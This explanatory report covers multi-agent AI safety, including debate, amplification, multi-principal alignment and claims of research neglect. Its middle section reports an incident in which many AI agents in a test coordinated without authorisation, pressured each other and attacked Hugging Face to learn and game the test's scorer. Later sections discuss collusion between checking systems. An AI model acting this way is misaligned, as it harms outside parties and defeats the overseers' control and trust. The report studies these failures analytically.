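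If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the method rejects the claim. This is a safe way to fail, but it could make debate less useful for engineering, where one bad part often ruins the whole. The theory is also still changing. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers corrected it.

A working debate protocol would be only part of an argument that an AI system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out the other parts in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Their argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the agent will stay honest once in use, and its work can tolerate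 some errors. Kenton and colleagues' results are relevant to the first two claims, but only in mathematics. To support the third, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the agent while it is in use. They present their argument as a sketch with open problems.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, also uses an AI system to help a person judge things beyond her ability, but it replaces the opponent with assistants. The manager would split her question about the solvent into smaller ones, such as whether anything on the route can spark and whether the floor can bear the weight. Copies of the AI system would answer these, and she would combine their answers. Developers would then train the system to give the combined answer directly. The improved system could help her with harder questions, and the cycle would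 repeat.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that this might be safe because everything the stronger system learns comes from a process that a human supervised. Human time is limited, so in practice developers would also train models to imitate how the manager splits questions and combines answers.

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and in theory the two methods can settle the same class of questions. In amplification, the manager or a model of her must think of a question that would expose a false answer, whereas in debate the opponent looks for the weak point. If the manager never thinks to ask about the charger timer, amplification may miss it, while a good opponent has a reason to bring it up.

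Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, trains AI assistants to help people evaluate another AI system's work. People then use this help to supply the rewards that train that system, and can repeat the process for harder tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues group it with debate and amplification because all three use AI's growing abilities to strengthen human judgement.

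### Debate as a way to get better answers

"Multi-agent debate" often refers to a different kind of method, which aims to make answers more accurate. Du and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Elasky and colleagues describe such methods as round-table discussions, in which the models may settle the answer by majority vote.

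These discussions don't require a human judge, opposed rewards, or any learning by the models. They can correct a mistake that only one copy makes. But if all the copies share a false belief, or have all learned to tell users what they want to hear, they have no reason to challenge each other. A higher score for such a method therefore doesn't show that a person could use it to supervise a system more capable than they are.

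### One principal and one system to align

Debate involves two players, but there may be only one AI system to align. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. Irving and colleagues recommend this arrangement because it keeps the two sides equally strong. They also consider letting each player see the other's internal activity, so that a single agent would in effect compete against itself. In another variant, a new pair of agents makes the statements at each step. Designers can choose whichever number of agents helps the judge most, whereas neither Arden nor Birch can decide how many other agents use the dock.

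The second player may also be needed only during training. Irving and colleagues note that a trained system can answer the question without a debate. The manager's case would then move from single/multi to single/single on Critch and Krueger's grid.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as the problem of getting any number of humans and AI systems to agree on any number of objectives. In its table of earlier frameworks, neither debate nor amplification handles many agents or many objectives. Nayebi adds that debate relies on a correct and unbiased judge.

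The five firms can't supply such a judge for their main disagreement. A debate could establish how many minutes of delay plan A would cause, but not whether those minutes matter more than a van firm's fair share of slots. Michael similarly argues in his talk that debaters need to know what the principal values before they can tell which arguments are relevant, and that one debater can't serve all principals because they value different things.

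Even if debate works perfectly, it doesn't solve the clash between the booking agents either. Suppose Arden's owner has two flawless debaters argue over whether her truck should wait or rush. The honest answer is to rush, because that is better for Arden whatever Birch does, and no opponent can refute it. Birch's owner holds her own debate and gets the same answer, so both trucks rush.

A good debater might add that both firms would gain from an agreement to wait, but the debate wouldn't give either agent a reason to keep it.

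### Can training with other agents teach cooperation?

Training AI systems together may do more than help a judge. Richard Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* lists arguments about AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, without endorsing all of them. One is that multi-agent training makes important new safety techniques possible. His main example is work by Gillian Hadfield and others on agents that learn the norms of a group. If booking agents learned to take turns in training, for instance, they might keep doing so at a real dock. Ngo also mentions tentative ideas for selecting obedient agents in multi-agent environments.

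Ngo also makes two less hopeful claims. Multi-agent training may be among the most dangerous ways to build AGI, since competition with other people plausibly helped make humans deceptive and hungry for power. It may also cause ordinary safety methods to fail, because agents trained among other agents can acquire skills and motives that aren't in any agent's reward function. In the comments, one reader objects that honesty evolved in human groups too. Another replies that cooperation evolved under particular conditions that AI training might not reproduce. For example, people who helped their relatives also helped copies of their own genes survive.

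Both readers assume that agents learn whatever their surroundings reward, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment supports this assumption. Some of the critics in the experiment were instructed to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. These critics often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did, and they picked at ambiguities in the wording of problems just as much as critics instructed to attack. The reward for winning had overridden the instruction to be fair. A habit learned in a mathematics game might not carry over to a booking agent, but if it did, it would be unlikely to teach the agent to give way to other trucks.

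Ngo's claim may be right about multi-agent training in general without applying to debate. When developers train an agent to follow group norms, they include other agents because the trainee will later have to interact with similar agents. This training directly addresses multi-agent risk. It has to make cooperation worthwhile for the agents, for instance by having them meet repeatedly or by penalizing them for rushing.

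The norms also have to match those of agents trained elsewhere, or the agents will clash like the cars that had learned American and Indian driving rules. Arden's agent might learn that firms use the eight o'clock slot on alternate days, and Birch's might learn that it goes to whoever arrives first. If Birch's truck arrived first on Arden's day, both agents would send their trucks into the bay.

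## How should cases that mix the three be classified?

A clash between booking agents that learned different norms involves both a training method and an interaction risk. Many real cases are similarly mixed.

Three tests help to classify mixed cases. They draw on distinctions that Hammond and colleagues, Dafoe and colleagues, and Critch and Krueger make separately. The combination is this report's own and not an established standard.

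- The one-agent test: Would the failure remain if only one AI agent were involved? If it would disappear or become much milder, the case involves multi-agent risk.
- The agreement test: Would the failure remain if all the principals wanted the same outcome? If it would disappear, the case has a multi-principal part.
- The purpose test: Are the several agents the source of the problem, or did somebody choose them as a method of aligning or overseeing AI? If somebody chose them for that purpose, the case involves a multi-agent alignment technique.

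In the one-agent test, the agent could either do everybody's work or act among parties that follow a fixed routine and don't react to it. These versions give different results for two sellers whose agents keep prices high. If a single agent set both prices, it could charge as much as a monopolist, so the harm would remain and the test would miss the collusion. But if the rival's price never changed, the agent would have nobody to collude with. The table therefore assumes that other parties don't react.

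| Case | With one agent | If the principals agreed | Role of the several agents | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's agent misreads its instructions | Remains | Remains | None | Ordinary misalignment |
| Arden's three agents undo each other's bookings | Disappears | Remains | Source | Multi-agent risk |
| Arden's and Birch's agents both rush | Disappears | Disappears | Source | Multi-agent risk with a multi-principal part |
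| One allocator neglects the van firms | Remains | Disappears | None | Multi-principal alignment |
| Two sellers' agents keep prices high | Disappears | Remains | Source | Multi-agent risk |
| Two systems argue over the solvent plan, but the manager still misjudges it | Remains | Remains | Method | Technique that fell short |
| The two arguing systems collude | Disappears | Remains | Method and source | Multi-agent risk inside a technique |
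| Models for several communities feed one summary, which omits a small group's view | Remains | Disappears | Method | Technique for a multi-principal problem |

The clash between Arden and Birch has two causes, and removing either would end it. If Birch's trucks always waited, Arden's agent would rush and Birch would lose, but the firms wouldn't end up with a result that both wanted to change. If both firms cared only about their combined points, both agents would wait, because waiting would give the higher total whatever the other agent did. So the dock's owner could fine agents for rushing, or the firms could pool their profits. Pooling wouldn't help Arden's three conflicting agents, because they already work for the same firm.

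The agreement test applies only to principals. Buyers who pay inflated prices don't instruct the pricing agents, so their conflict with the sellers doesn't make the case multi-principal. It would become multi-principal if a regulator required the agents to serve buyers as well.

### Replacing rival agents with a shared one

Giving one agent everybody's work may be a remedy, even though it is a poor test. If an allocator controlled both firms' trucks, it could make both wait, and the firms would get 6 points in total instead of 2. In the earlier example with two time slots, it could cut the total delay from 120 minutes to 20. It wouldn't need promises or threats, because it would have no other agent to persuade.

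The allocator would still have to decide who gets the eight o'clock slot. Its designers would need a rule for combining the firms' wishes, and each firm might gain by misreporting what it wants. Each firm would also lose the agent that acts for it alone. A single software fault or hacker could now stop every truck at the dock.

Firms must also be willing to stay in the scheme. Suppose Arden leaves and sends its own agent to the dock. If the allocator keeps Birch's truck waiting, Arden gets 4 points by rushing, more than the 3 it got as a member. But if the allocator lets Birch's truck rush whenever Arden's is outside the scheme, Arden gets only 1 and does better to stay. A shared agent can solve the cooperation problem, but only if it can respond to firms that bypass it or the dock's owner can stop them.

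Sharing an agent is a bad idea where the public relies on competition. If two sellers let one agent set their prices, they would not compete on price, and their customers would pay the monopoly price.

### The Hugging Face incident

The tests are harder to apply to real events. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had its own task, and OpenAI intended them to work in isolation.

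METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

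OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Only the last two require more than one agent, though OpenAI doesn't itself divide the list.

There is good evidence that individual agents were misaligned before they met. METR found that agents usually started looking for ways to cheat because their task was impossible, and discovered the other agents in the process. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI's technical report also describes an agent in a training run in May that used a stranger's exposed access token to look for a file on Hugging Face, apparently without help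 from other agents.

Interaction then changed what the agents could do. METR writes that the board played a "critical role" because it let agents share discoveries and coordinate long operations. METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached the same milestones alone. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. If an experiment ended that agent's run, only other agents could use the result. Agents with little budget left sometimes volunteered for these experiments, and others pressured them to.

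The agents also affected each other's willingness to take part. Of 533 agents that were active on the board before and during the attack, over 90% joined in. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Agents sometimes restrained each other too. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

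The agents' stated reasons suggest that the group more often gave them a way to act than a reason to act. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. One agent gave both kinds of reason when it wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue.

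With only one agent, the cheating would still have happened, but the attack would probably have been smaller, and some of the experiments would have been impossible. By the one-agent test, the incident therefore counts as both ordinary misalignment and multi-agent risk. It has no multi-principal part, because OpenAI was the agents' only principal and Hugging Face was a victim. Using many agents wasn't an alignment technique either, because OpenAI ran them to measure their abilities, not to have them oversee each other.

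This makes the incident quite different from the clash between Arden's and Birch's agents, which were loyal to their firms but failed to cooperate. It is closer to the example of two misaligned agents that cooperated perfectly to keep the dock empty, because in both cases better cooperation between the agents made things worse for their principals.

It is hard to say how much worse interaction made the real incident. METR cautions that coordination may have distracted the agents as well as helped them. The agents sometimes got in each other's way, and by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, they still hadn't found a general way to trick the scorer. METR also relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and those systems made errors. Rerunning the same test without letting the agents communicate would give better evidence of what interaction added.

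The origins of the behaviour are less certain still, because METR's investigation didn't cover training. OpenAI reports that agents in training occasionally improvised ways to communicate when they had no official tool for it. The company believes this habit grew out of training with such a tool, because collaboration was useful in that setting. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant over the training run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

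The incident had both kinds of cause, so it needs both kinds of remedy. OpenAI plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which would help even if each agent worked alone. It also plans to isolate agents more strictly and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI calls this last part "multi-agent alignment", yet another use of the term, which here means keeping each agent aligned when other agents try to influence it.

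### Are copies of one model one agent or many?

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single research model. The rest were instances of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One could therefore describe the incident as one system acting in hundreds of places at once, with no interaction between agents. The whole incident would then be ordinary misalignment.

Critch and Krueger's criterion, that connections are fast within a unit and slower between units, suggests instead that these agents were separate units. Each agent had its own task and its own isolated computer, and could learn what the others knew only by reading their messages. A shared origin also doesn't make agents one system. Critch and Krueger discuss research in which a single training process produces several agents that later act separately, each on its own information.

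The agents' conduct mostly supports counting them as many agents rather than one. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove their identity to each other, which a single system wouldn't need to do. METR found at least 19 agents that posted public keys for this purpose.

In other ways the agents behaved like parts of a whole. They often understood one another's terse messages, which seem to make no sense without context. METR suggests this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. METR also didn't notice agents that exploited the others' work without contributing, as a selfish player would in a public goods game. This might be because the agents were similar, or because of their training. An OpenAI researcher pointed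 out that they had learned to collaborate in certain settings, and METR didn't investigate further.

Agents can share a goal and still be separate. For such cases, Critch and Krueger recommend the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which several units pursue one objective, but each observes only part of the situation and chooses its own actions. If Arden's three agents share the goal of unloading the trucks quickly, the forklift agent still has to find out what the slot agent has booked.

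Whether to count several AI systems as one agent or many also depends on the question. Critch and Krueger themselves treat a collection of systems as one when they judge its total effect. If rival teams' AI systems fought a war that left the world uninhabitable, they say, those systems would together amount to one dangerously misaligned system. They also warn that AI systems might coordinate unexpectedly well, such as by forming a group that can bargain collectively with states or powerful companies. Hugging Face had good reason to treat the attack as a single intrusion, but OpenAI has to count many agents because it wants to know how they influenced each other and how to stop that influence.

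### Collusion between systems that check each other

In the table, collusion between the two systems that argue over the solvent counts as a multi-agent risk inside a multi-agent technique. Any method in which one AI system checks another depends on the checker's independence. If the two cooperate against the overseer, the checker adds no protection, and the overseer may trust the result more than she would trust one from a single system.

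Independence between checkers matters even when they don't collude. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same flaw only 1% of the time. If they are copies with identical blind spots, both will miss it 10% of the time, and the second checker is useless. If they collude, neither figure applies, because a checker may not report flaws it has found.

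Shared blind spots and collusion call for different remedies. A checker built on a different model may notice what the first model misses, but it won't help if the two have a reason to cooperate. Preventing collusion depends on what the systems gain from cooperating and whether they can coordinate, and researchers study the same two factors in pricing agents. Research on collusion belongs to both multi-agent risk and alignment methods that use several agents, because collusion arises from interaction between agents and affects whether the checking works.

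METR faced a version of the problem in its own investigation. It had only six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case in which the model lied about what it had read, but couldn't rule this out. It also worried that reading the transcripts might make the model more likely to collude.

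METR observed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious material under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the omission was intentional. This kind of sympathetic misreading is a weakness of the checker, and a single AI system could make the same mistake when reading any text. It would be collusion only if the checker were cooperating with the agents it was supposed to assess.

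### Users as agents

"Multi-agent" can also mean that the human user counts as one of the agents. In the 2026 talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques argues that language models can still explain how to build a bomb or try to manipulate their users because safety training treats the user as a static environment. Real users adapt to what the model does. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request until the model complies, and training on a fixed set of requests won't prepare a model for this.

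This is the game-theoretic sense of "agent". These failures involve only one AI system, so they aren't multi-agent risk in the narrower sense, and one person's conversation with a chatbot remains a single/single case. Some of these failures have a multi-principal part if the user counts as a principal, since a user who wants help building a bomb is in conflict with a developer who wants the model to refuse.

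The remedy, however, is a multi-agent alignment technique. Jaques uses multi-agent reinforcement learning for red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. She reports large improvements in practice and says that this can produce a provably safe model. Such a proof covers only the behaviour and opponents that its assumptions describe. A model that no user could trick might still rush at the dock, since it can do that without being tricked.

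Jaques argues persuasively for modelling how people respond, and she applies the argument beyond misuse, attributing the way language models distort people's writing to training that ignores users' reactions. But a laboratory could follow all her advice without testing what its agents do when they meet another company's agents.

### Should researchers study the three together?

The three subjects share much of their theory. The same kind of payoff table can describe two firms at a dock, voters who might misreport their preferences, or two debaters with opposed rewards. The training methods also overlap, since debate, red-teaming and learning group norms can all involve several agents that learn from each other.

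A method from one area can also cause problems in another. If OpenAI is right about where the improvised message boards came from, training for useful teamwork contributed to harmful cooperation. Researchers who studied only teamwork, or only isolated agents, might have missed this connection.

Real deployments will often combine all three. At a future dock, the firms' own agents might bargain with a shared allocator while other AI systems check the allocator's decisions. Stricter checks could change what the agents reveal, and therefore how well the allocator serves the firms. Separate studies of bargaining, voting and oversight wouldn't show these effects.

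But the three remain different problems even though they share tools. Critch and Krueger recommend research on programs that can read each other's code, which can reach cooperative outcomes that ordinary players can't. Suppose each booking agent runs the same program, which waits if the other agent's code is identical to its own and rushes otherwise. Both agents wait, and each firm gets 3 points. If Arden switches to a different program, Birch's agent rushes and Arden gets at most 1, so neither firm has a reason to switch. This solves the prisoner's dilemma without a fine or a shared allocator.

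Critch and Krueger think the same research could help when one AI system oversees another and can inspect its code. But they warn it could also lead to methods that help AI systems coordinate with each other and leave humans out. If the two systems arguing over the solvent could read each other's code, they might find it easier to collude, just as the booking agents found it easier to wait. Better cooperation would therefore help at the dock but put the manager at risk. It wouldn't settle how much weight the allocator should give the van firms.

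## Who says multi-agent risk is neglected, and what exactly do they claim?

Several researchers have written that AI safety pays too little attention to multi-agent problems, but they differ in which problems they have in mind and what they mean by "too little".

Calling a problem neglected can mean that it gets a small share of a field's work, little work in total, or little work relative to its importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on AI safety and 50 of them study interaction between agents. A few years later the field has 4,000 people, of whom 120 study interaction. The share has fallen from 5% to 3%, yet more than twice as many people work on the problem. The counts don't show whether 120 people are too few, because that depends on how much harm interaction is likely to cause and how much of it more research could prevent.

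### Work on one human and one AI system

In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that much of the technical research cited as relevant to catastrophic risks from AI focused primarily on single/single delegation. Their claim is about the share of research under labels such as "AI safety" and "AGI safety" only, and "much of" doesn't specify how large that share is. They also understood why researchers had started there, since it is still hard in many domains to make an AI system do what even one person wants.

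Their review of five earlier research agendas gives the claim some support. They found that four of the five don't directly address AI systems that serve multiple stakeholders. The exception, a 2015 list of research priorities by Stuart Russell and others, touches on the problem in a section on law and ethics. But research can go beyond the single/single cell by adding humans or by adding AI systems, and the review records only whether the agendas added humans, so it is evidence about multi-principal alignment, not multi-agent risk. The sample is also small, and an agenda shows what its authors hoped to do rather than what the field did.

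Critch and Krueger complain separately in their preface that no technical agenda they knew of discussed existential risk from AI at length. This complaint isn't specific to multi-agent risk, since a long study of how one AI system might cause human extinction would answer it. They also decline to rank their 29 research directions, so they don't claim that multi-agent work gets too little attention for its importance compared with the other directions.

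### Critch's scores for ten research areas

Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) did try to rank ten areas, scoring each out of 10 for how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He also scored how much contributions to each area help existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks as morally serious as human extinction. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he made them with almost no deference to other researchers.

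| Research area | Humans/AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | Zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
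| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (making AI reasoning understandable) | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability for the effects of AI | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

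The second column gives the simplest situation to which each area applies, and "zero" means that this situation involves no human.

A reader looking for multi-agent risk in the table will probably stop at multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together by trial and error. Critch scored its neglect at only 4 in 2020 and expected 0 by 2030, because the field was growing fast. He scored its helpfulness at only 2, because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Yet he thinks that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complex behaviour of multi-agent systems, and from people underestimating it. These views are consistent, because a field can train many agents together and do little to make them safe.

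The neglect scores also mix different meanings of "neglected". Critch describes human–robot interaction as an established and vibrant field, but he scored it 4 for 2020 because he would like nearly all AI researchers to move into it. He says he would have given it 3 on size alone. He calls accountability both very small and highly neglected relative to what he would like. Fairness gets only 3 because many people work on it, but he considers the narrower area of fairness work for the sake of society-wide safety quite neglected.

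Critch lists the areas from least to most socially complex and says this order roughly matches increasing importance and neglect. His scores support the claim about importance better than the claim about neglect. The four single/single areas average 4.0 for neglect in 2020, and the three areas with several humans average 5.0. For helpfulness, the averages are about 4.8 and 7.0. His case for moving beyond single/single work therefore depends more on how much good he thinks the other work would do than on how few people do it.

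The table has no row for debate or for multi-agent risk as such. Critch considered only areas in which groups of people already worked and published, so the table couldn't have included a topic that nobody studied.

### "Underappreciated and understudied"

The strongest wording comes from Hammond and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that the risks from advanced multi-agent systems "have been systematically underappreciated and understudied". They say this is because such systems were still rare or ran in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, because researchers hadn't yet solved the simpler problem of making one advanced system safe, and because addressing many of the risks requires people from several disciplines.

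The rarity of multi-agent systems is a weaker explanation for the neglect of multi-agent risk than it was in 2025, now that hundreds of agents have taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

"Understudied" could refer to any of the three meanings of neglect, but Hammond and colleagues make more specific claims elsewhere in their report. They write that the vast majority of AI safety research has focused on a single AI system, often with a single human implicitly in the background. This is a claim about the share of research, and they support it with seven examples rather than a count. They also write that there are "very few investigations" of whether safety methods that use several AI systems can withstand collusion, which is a claim about the absolute amount of work.

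Third, Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to do too little about many multi-agent risks, because these are collective action problems, in which everyone would benefit from a solution but nobody gains enough to pay for it alone. Companies have good reason to develop ways for agents to communicate, because these make their products more useful, but less reason to build tools for reporting incidents. Arden would pay for an agent that can talk to Birch's, but a public record of every jam at the dock would mostly help other firms. If this is right, the neglect could continue even after everybody has recognised the problem.

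The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report and, according to the report, funds research on these risks, so it has an interest in the subject getting more attention. That is a reason to want an independent count, though it doesn't make the claims false.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish multi-agent risk, multi-principal alignment and alignment methods that use several agents, which others confuse. They describe safety research as mostly about single systems, but they call a growing number of safety proposals, including debate, "implicitly multi-agent". They discuss pluralistic alignment, in which one agent acts for several principals, under ethics, and call it a partial solution to the conflicts that can arise between agents with different principals.

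Even with these distinctions, classifying a particular paper isn't easy. Hammond and colleagues cite seven works as examples of single-system research, and on the same page they cite three of them again as examples of implicitly multi-agent safety proposals. Two of the three are the papers that proposed amplification and recursive reward modelling. Both descriptions are reasonable, because these methods use several AI systems to align one system with one person. Whether the papers count as multi-agent or single-system research depends on whether one counts the AI systems they involve or the systems that people want to align.

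### Claims from 2026

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, writes that researchers typically treat alignment as a property of individual AI systems, although interactions and feedback loops shape societies of humans and machines. He expects the risks that emerge from these dynamics to become a major source of harm.

This isn't yet a claim that few people study interaction, because a field can frame a problem badly and still do plenty of work on it. Großmann himself notes that alignment research has expanded to populations of interacting agents. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who found that multi-agent organisations can become better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned. He also quotes Anthropic as saying in 2026 that neither greater intelligence nor individual alignment naturally produces coordination. At least one large AI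 developer now publicly accepts the basic point, so "underappreciated" is harder to defend than it was in 2025, though acknowledging a problem is much easier than working on it.

### What Christiano and Critch disagreed about

In the comments under Critch's 2020 post, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate paper, questioned how much important work was missing. Critch had written that alignment work is generally unhelpful to existential safety because it speeds up the deployment of powerful AI and leaves society less time to agree on treaties. Christiano replied that alignment has a direct benefit, because developers who can control what their systems are trying to do can prevent them from competently pursuing things that nobody wants.

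Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose Arden will use a booking agent as soon as it gets 99% of bookings right. If research achieves 99% a year sooner, the agent starts work at the dock a year sooner but is no more reliable on the day it starts. Critch thinks real decisions are close to this. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Arden might then use better research to get an agent that is a little slower but makes fewer mistakes. Neither offered data on actual releases.

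They also disagreed about what counts as alignment work. Critch had warned that widespread use of individually aligned AI could make society too complicated for people to follow or hold to account. Christiano suggested making AI better at representing people's interests as they try to understand and influence society, and classed this as a single/single alignment problem. Critch answered that strengthening everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. He wants AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, which requires the systems to be transparent and visibly beneficial and fair.

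In the dock example, Christiano's approach would give Arden an agent that predicts how the other firms will react and protects Arden's interests accordingly. Critch would also want Birch to be able to check what the agent is doing and whether it is fair. An agent aligned in the narrow sense would need to allow these checks only if Arden wanted it to.

The other question was what society would manage without special research. Christiano pointed out that firms and governments already let people act together, and that these organisations could use aligned AI much as individuals would. AI systems representing different people could also interact through existing institutions such as markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but he thought the best responses were to improve the institutions directly, which mostly wouldn't look like AI research, and to make AI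 better at tasks that help guide society. Critch doubts that current legal norms could stably manage a world economy full of powerful aligned AI. In his post he also calls it a terrible idea to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied those questions couldn't check the answers.

Another commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested that experiments with today's agents might reveal harmful forms of coordination that are unique to AI and that a specific regulation could prevent. He asked why anyone would put all their hopes on single/single alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano replied that he wasn't recommending that, but wanted to understand why Critch considered the alternative much more important "even before considering neglectedness".

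This was a fair question, since Critch's scores also depend mostly on importance. Critch eventually answered that he put the largest part of his probability of an existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Christiano had already said that an argument about the relative sizes of the risks was the main thing that would change his mind. Critch gave his estimate without arguing for it, though he also pointed to a follow-up post with stories of how such failures might happen.

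The size of the research gap depends on whether Christiano or Critch is right. If Christiano is right, some of the work that seems to be missing is already being done under the name of alignment, and some of it is a job for lawyers and officials, so a count of technical papers on multi-agent risk would overstate the gap. If Critch is right, more papers on aligning single systems will not fill the gap.

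### Four faulty inferences

Confusing the three subjects, or the three meanings of neglect, can lead to arguments like these.

| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Researchers have studied debate thoroughly. Debate uses several AI agents. | Multi-agent risk is not neglected. |
| AI will have to serve many people who disagree. Doing this well matters a great deal. | Research on interaction between agents is underfunded. |
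| Aligning each AI system is not enough for safety. Aligned agents can still harm people when they interact. | Whatever is missing is multi-agent work. |
| Few AI safety papers use the term "multi-agent". | Nobody works on multi-agent risk. |

These are possible readings of the literature, not positions that the researchers above defend.

The argument from debate fails because it uses "multi-agent" in two senses. Most debate experiments measure whether a judge reaches the right answer, which has no bearing on the clash between Arden's and Birch's agents. The debate research that bears on interaction risk is about collusion between the debaters, and Hammond and colleagues found very few investigations of it. So interaction risk can be neglected even within the study of debate. The popularity of debate isn't evidence that interaction risk is neglected either, because the amount of work on one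 subject doesn't show how much the other gets.

The argument from serving many people has two gaps. First, a problem can be important and still have enough funding. Second, any funding shortage would be in research on voting rules, fair bargaining and honest reporting, which the allocator needs even when it is the only agent at the dock. A reader could easily misread Critch and Krueger's review of five agendas by taking its finding that four leave out multiple stakeholders as proof that few people study multiple AI systems. The two kinds of research overlap in cases such as the clash between Arden and Birch, but not in the conflict among Arden's three agents.

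Both premises of the argument from the limits of alignment are true, and Hammond and colleagues come close to making the argument. Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", they argue that aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together, and conclude that AI safety should put more effort into helping agents cooperate. That is a much weaker conclusion than that every problem alignment leaves unsolved is a multi-agent problem. In the same paragraph, they warn that criminals may misuse an aligned system and that it may cause harm through incompetence, both of which can happen with a single AI system. They add that when principals are severely at odds, it may be better not to deploy agents at all.

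Other critics of alignment also think much of what is missing lies outside multi-agent research. Großmann argues that people's values give no single fixed target for alignment, and that nobody can verify in general that a system will meet a chosen target. Both problems can arise with a single agent. For the risks that arise from interaction, he wants political, institutional and social measures alongside technical ones. When Critch rated research areas for helpfulness, he gave interpretability and accountability his highest scores and multi-agent reinforcement learning one of his lowest.

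Searching for the term "multi-agent" is a poor way to find out who works on multi-agent risk. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers have studied decentralised control and coordination in multi-agent systems for decades, mostly outside AI safety. The study of German petrol stations came from economists, who write about "algorithmic pricing" and "collusion". Critch files agent foundations under zero/single, although it includes game theory and results on how programs that can read each other's code cooperate. He also praises Thomas Dietterich's 2018 paper, *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*, for attending to the institutions around AI. A title search for "multi-agent" would miss that paper, but it had only eight citations when Critch wrote, which suggests that few AI researchers were following that line of work.

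The same search would also return work on round-table discussions between copies of one language model and on methods for training teams of game-playing agents, most of which has little to do with preventing harm.

Still, some of the older work may not apply to advanced AI. Hammond and colleagues argue that advanced AI brings phenomena absent from earlier technologies, and that these need new approaches. Decades of research on warehouse robots, which share one owner and one goal, may not help much with agents that bargain in natural language for rival firms. A defensible version of the claim is that few people within AI safety study harmful interaction between advanced agents. Testing it would require deciding who belongs to the field, reading the papers and not just their titles, and counting economists separately instead of leaving them out.

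## How much work does each of the three receive?

Researchers have counted AI safety papers and polled experts on priorities, but they built their categories for other purposes. To compare the three subjects, a reader first has to find out where the researchers placed debate, work on many principals, and interaction between agents in each count.

### Papers from three AI companies

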